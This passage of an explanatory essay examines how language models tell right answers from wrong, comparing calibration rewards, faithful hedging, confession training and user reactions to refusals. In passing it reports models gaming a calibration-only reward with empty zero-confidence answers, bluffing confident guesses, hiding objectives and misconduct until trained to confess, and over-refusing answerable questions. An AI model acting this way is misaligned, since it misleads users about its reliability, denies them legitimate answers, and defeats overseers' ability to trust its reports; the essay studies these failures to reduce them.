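The models still form a trade-off, since each one with a higher attempted accuracy has fewer right answers. But Carbon gave about 12 fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 and only 7 fewer right ones. How good its self-knowledge must be depends on how many of the 37 unanswered questions it could have answered correctly:

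| Carbon's accuracy if forced to answer | Right answers given up | Errors avoided | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 89% | 0.98 |
| 68% | 15% | 86% | 0.93 |
| 78% | 26% | 79% | 0.85 |
| 85% | 32% | 69% | 0.76 |

Carbon would need a forced-answer accuracy of at least about 78% to fall within the range that Yona and colleagues found. At 78%, it would have given up about a quarter of its right answers, close to the 28% they calculated for an AUROC of 0.85. But Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the test, scored 10 points below 78% while answering 90% of the questions. Carbon may know enough to reach 78%, since Gemini 3 Pro also had a large lead in accuracy when it came out. It seems more likely, though, that Carbon is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than the models in the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed.

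Argon's results on the first version of the test are less decisive, because its implied AUROC falls to 0.85 if we assume it would have answered 66% of the questions correctly when forced to answer. That accuracy is plausible, since *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 70.8% on AA-Omniscience.

Argon's low rate on version 1.1 is also odd. It had been 15% on the first version, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Removing easy questions lowered most models' net scores, but Argon's rose from 42 to 46. The new question set alone doesn't easily explain this, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between models on version 1.1 and about comparing rates across versions.

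Even if Carbon is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, its internal signal of which are wrong may be no better. Artificial Analysis tested both Gemini 4 models with high reasoning, so they could compare several possible answers before replying, much as the consistency check did for GPT-5. Training may also have taught Carbon to use a signal that earlier models already had. Either explanation would weaken the claim that models must give up many right answers to avoid errors, without showing that newer networks hold more information about their own mistakes.

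Yona and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model cannot report errors it does not represent internally. But the experiment does not rule out a readout failure, in which the model represents the error but the training does not connect that representation to its report.

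Carbon's advantage over Argon doesn't have to come from new facts either. If both would get 68% right when forced to answer, their sensitivity (d′) is nearly the same, at about 2.1 for Carbon and 2.0 for Argon. Their criterion (c) differs more, at about 0 for Carbon and 0.5 for Argon. On that assumption, Google raised accuracy by 10 points just by making the model more willing to answer.

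## What does each explanation imply for making models honest?

Gemini 4 Carbon may make few errors because it has a good internal signal of whether its answers are right, because it makes good use of an ordinary signal, or because it answers cautiously. To get the same result from another model, a developer would first need to know what is wrong with that model. If it guesses too readily, new scores and rewards can fix that. If its words don't reflect its internal signal, training can connect the two. If the signal is missing, the developer has to add facts or have something outside the model check its answers. The wrong remedy can do harm. For example, penalising errors in a model with no usable signal removes right and wrong answers alike.

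### Changing what a guess earns

A better policy should make a model decline the answers it is least sure of, without changing what it knows. Open rubrics and rewards for abstention have both reduced errors, though some small models learned to treat every question the same way. Permission to abstain may sometimes be enough. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) analysed 42,845 responses and found that models invented fewer references in every category when the prompt permitted abstention. The drop was largest for real but obscure works. However, a length-matched condition reduced invented references almost as much in the study's registered analysis, so permission may not explain the whole drop.

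The danger is that a model becomes too cautious. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Meta's large model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions.

### Matching the wording to the model's own consistency

Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty" as an alternative to choosing between answering and declining. The model answers, but words each claim to match how consistently it would repeat it. "He was born on 3 July" would mean that the model would probably give the same date if asked again. "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" would mean that it might well give a different one.

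Developers can test whether a claim is faithful without knowing the right answer, by comparing the claim's wording with the model's further answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Kalai's birthday, which shows that it should have hedged, regardless of when he was born. Developers could therefore train for faithfulness on questions without an answer key. Yona and colleagues argue that this makes faithfulness achievable even if networks contain no general marker of truth.

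For the same reason, faithful uncertainty does not prevent confident errors. If a model answers "Chicago" every time someone asks where Barack Obama was born, giving that answer without a hedge is faithful. The consistency check on SimpleQA gives a rough idea of how many confident errors would remain. If GPT-5 had hedged the answers that failed the check instead of withholding them, about 30 of its 44 wrong answers per 100 questions would have carried a hedge, and the other 14 would have sounded as certain as before.

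Hedging also keeps right answers that abstaining would lose, such as those of the model that always reports 60% confidence. It helps less in the GPT-5 example, where only about 7 of the 37 hedged answers would have been right. At that rate, a hedged answer is mainly useful as something to check.

Training can make models express their uncertainty much more faithfully. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) taught small models to attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that matched the models' consistency. The models also had to predict how faithful their scores were. Among replies with above-average faithfulness, training gave more weight to those with accurate predictions. A second model then turned the scores into hedges.

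They trained on 2,000 questions about obscure subjects and tested on ten datasets. On a revised version of the faithfulness score described earlier, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.60 to 0.84. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their faithfulness. The training also rewarded correct answers and factual calibration, so it used an answer key, although the faithfulness reward didn't need one.

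A model could also learn to sound uncertain without its hedges reflecting its actual uncertainty, for example by hedging whenever a question names someone obscure. Fixed training examples can teach false doubt if they train the model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it knows. Post-training can also make a model's answers less varied. If it made DeepSeek-V3 say "3 July" every time, that unhedged answer would become faithful even though the model had learned nothing about Kalai.

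### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to train a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the formula

reward = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts.

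Suppose a model trained with RLCR gives an answer that has a 40% chance of being right. If it claims certainty, it gains 1 point when right and loses 1 when wrong, for an average of −0.2. If it reports 40% confidence, it averages 0.16, the most that any stated confidence can earn. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns at most p² on average, when the stated confidence equals p. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its true confidence. RLCR doesn't discourage guessing, since even a blind guess at a birthday has a slightly positive expected reward if the model reports almost no confidence in it.

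Some measures of calibration would not work in this formula. The logarithmic score also rewards a model for reporting its true confidence, but an answer with a 40% chance of being correct would then earn about −0.27 on average. The model would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and report zero confidence, which earns 0. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model did something similar. It achieved perfect calibration by giving empty or trivial answers, which were always wrong, and reporting zero confidence in them.

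They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which come with passages to read, and removed some of the relevant passages. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. The model did not train on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, which test memory.

| | Accuracy | Average calibration error | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
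| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA, ordinary reward | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA, RLCR | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA, ordinary reward | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA, RLCR | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR seems to have fixed how the model reports its confidence. The ordinarily trained model's stated confidence was useless for picking out errors, but the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. The stated confidence of the RLCR model came close to that, so the training may only have had to teach the model to express a signal it already had. Prompting alone did much less. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

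SimpleQA is closest to the birthday case, and there the improvement was much smaller. Reporting the model's overall accuracy, 12%, as the confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.11, where lower is better. RLCR scored 0.24, so its confidence, taken at face value, was worse than that baseline. Across several sampled answers to the same question, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to more than one, though only one could be right.

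A successor, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), addresses this last problem by training a model to list several candidate answers with a confidence for each. The confidences had to add up to no more than 1 when only one answer could be right. On a medical dataset, where several diagnoses could be plausible, each list of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate replies from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right less often, at 43% compared with 55%, so the method suits a reader who will check several possibilities. Another successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

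### Rewarding a confession

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write a separate confession after its main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

An experiment with arithmetic puzzles shows why separate rewards may matter. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started with a small model that already admitted many of its failures, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. Because failed attempts score below average, this training tends to weaken the admissions in them along with the mistakes. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admissions from this effect raised the share of admitted failures by 19 percentage points.

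The results also depended heavily on chance. Across 20 runs of the same training procedure, the final models solved 34–49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. Shielding the admissions did not reliably reduce this variation. Penalizing the model for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts roughly halved the variation, but the models then solved fewer puzzles. Rewarding admissions directly can also work, but only while the model still admits some failures. So a model can stop admitting errors even if nobody rewards it for hiding them.

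According to *Split Personality Training*, models that had learned to confess rarely failed to report misbehaviour. Yona and colleagues report that this ability did not extend to hallucinations. They attribute this to a missing signal but give no figures.

The two tasks also differ in what the model can check. A model that ignored an instruction can reread the instruction and its own reply. If it invented a birthday, it has to rely on an internal signal, because nothing in the conversation contradicts the date. Some signal usually exists, since P(True), which gives a model almost the same task as a confession, can pick out many wrong answers. If confessions identified no hallucinations, the training would have failed to use a signal that a simple question can bring out. If confessions caught doubtful guesses but missed confident errors, the result would fit Yona and colleagues' explanation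 much better.

Researchers could settle this by comparing confessions with P(True) on the same factual answers. They would also have to count false confessions, since a model that confessed to everything would catch every error. *Did you lie?* (2026) shows that this is a risk. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to inventing citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to do so, compared with 1 of 40 for two Qwen models.

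Training models to admit factual errors may work better than training them to confess misconduct and hoping this transfers to factual errors. *Split Personality Training* also describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which taught models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. The models then became more willing to admit hidden objectives, which is transfer in the opposite direction, from facts to misconduct.

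### When there is no signal to use

For errors that leave no usable trace, developers can add knowledge, let the model search, or check its answers against an outside source, as the Licensing Oracle does. New knowledge should turn errors into right answers, which is better for users than a hedge or a refusal, but it can't cover every obscure fact. Adding it can also have side effects. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on new facts made models forget similar ones, and Fu and colleagues found that it made some models worse at judging what they knew.

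Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs self-knowledge even when it can search. It no longer has to store every fact, but it still has to decide when to search and what to do when a web page contradicts its memory. They cite studies in which search agents used their tools far more than necessary. Tests that grade only the final answer don't detect this, because good search results can make up for poor self-knowledge.

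A developer who can't rely on an internal signal could make the system search on every factual question, or estimate how obscure the subject is from outside data, such as the Wikipedia page views in Cheang and colleagues' study. But if the source is wrong, search can increase false confidence, as incorrect sentences did in Fu and colleagues' tests.

### Will people accept "I don't know"?

Developers may reject all these remedies if users prefer confident answers, and some evidence suggests they do. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions each, with true or invented answers. For most participants, some of the replies were refusals instead. People were most satisfied with true answers, then invented ones, then refusals, although they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding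 a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, but had no clear effect when 4 were.

Developers who train models on ratings like these will teach the models to invent answers instead of refusing. The refusals also didn't make participants trust the other answers more. The participants were right not to, because the researchers had assigned refusals without regard to difficulty, and half of the remaining answers were false in every condition. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a model whose refusals made its other answers more reliable. The participants also had nothing to lose by believing an invented answer.

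Outside such an experiment, wrong answers cause harm that satisfaction ratings don't measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people difficult questions along with AI advice that was always wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" replies. People with the advice were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors reduced the effect but did not remove it.

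Hedges may be a better compromise than refusals. In a 2024 experiment described in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people's own answers more accurate, but also made people less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) asked people to judge an AI's moves in a puzzle. People accepted 78% of the wrong moves when the AI's messages were generic, 57% when it described its moves, and 36% when it hedged. They also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. In a smaller test where the model decided when to hedge, people accepted 50% of the wrong moves, and their judgment did not improve in the same way. The benefit therefore depends on the model hedging in the right places, which again requires a good signal and readout.

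Yona and colleagues add that a model can hedge only part of a reply. In a long biography, it could mark one doubtful date and state the rest plainly. They also limit their proposal to factual questions, since expressing doubt would add little to a poem. Some developers already accept models that decline to answer fairly often, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.5.

### Is a hallucination dishonest?

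*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) distinguishes honesty, which means saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which means saying what is true. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides false statements into capability failures, where a model expresses a wrong belief, and dishonesty, where it misrepresents its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is made to get the listener to accept it as true. It explicitly separates lies from hallucinations.

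These definitions don't fit guesses well. When DeepSeek-V3 answered "3 July", it apparently had no firm belief about Kalai's birthday that the answer could contradict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that when an agent gives some probability to several answers, one can interpret a question in different ways, including as asking whether the agent believes any answer. On that reading, the honest reply was "no". Answering "3 July" without qualification is therefore not a lie in the MASK sense, but it misrepresents the model's uncertainty.

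How dishonest this is depends on where the fault lies:

- **Policy.** If a model's doubt reaches the decision to answer and the model still answers flatly because guessing pays, the charge of dishonesty is strongest. A student who guesses in an exam deceives nobody, because the examiner knows that students guess. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday has no such warning.
- **Readout.** If the doubt never reaches the decision, the reply still misrepresents what the network contains, but the process that chose the words had no access to it. "Dishonest" then describes the whole system better than the choice to answer.
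- **Missing signal.** If nothing in the network marks the answer as doubtful, the error is an honest mistake, however confident it sounds.

An honesty test that counts only errors can't tell these cases apart. It has to record how the model worded each answer and, separately, how confident the model was. The table uses agreement with the model's further answers as the measure of confidence:

| Reply | Further answers mostly agree | Further answers mostly conflict |
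|---|---|---|
| Flat and right | Knowledge | Lucky bluff |
| Flat and wrong | Honest mistake | Bluff |
| Hedged, right or wrong | Needless hedge | Honest guess |

Counting errors is a poor way to measure honesty. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong and never hedge. The first would give the same answers if asked again, while the second is guessing on 30 questions and gets 10 of them right. By error count they are equally honest, although the second misrepresented its uncertainty 30 times and the first never did. A third model that made 40 errors, all suitably hedged, would rank last. Counting errors also rewards developers for teaching models more facts, which would make the second model more accurate even if it still presented its guesses as certain whenever it didn't know the answer.

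Even the better test depends on which signal counts as the model's confidence. A probe might detect uncertainty behind the first model's repeated errors, as probes did for some of the confident errors Simhi and colleagues studied. Those errors would then look like readout failures, but a test based only on consistency would wrongly count them as honest mistakes.
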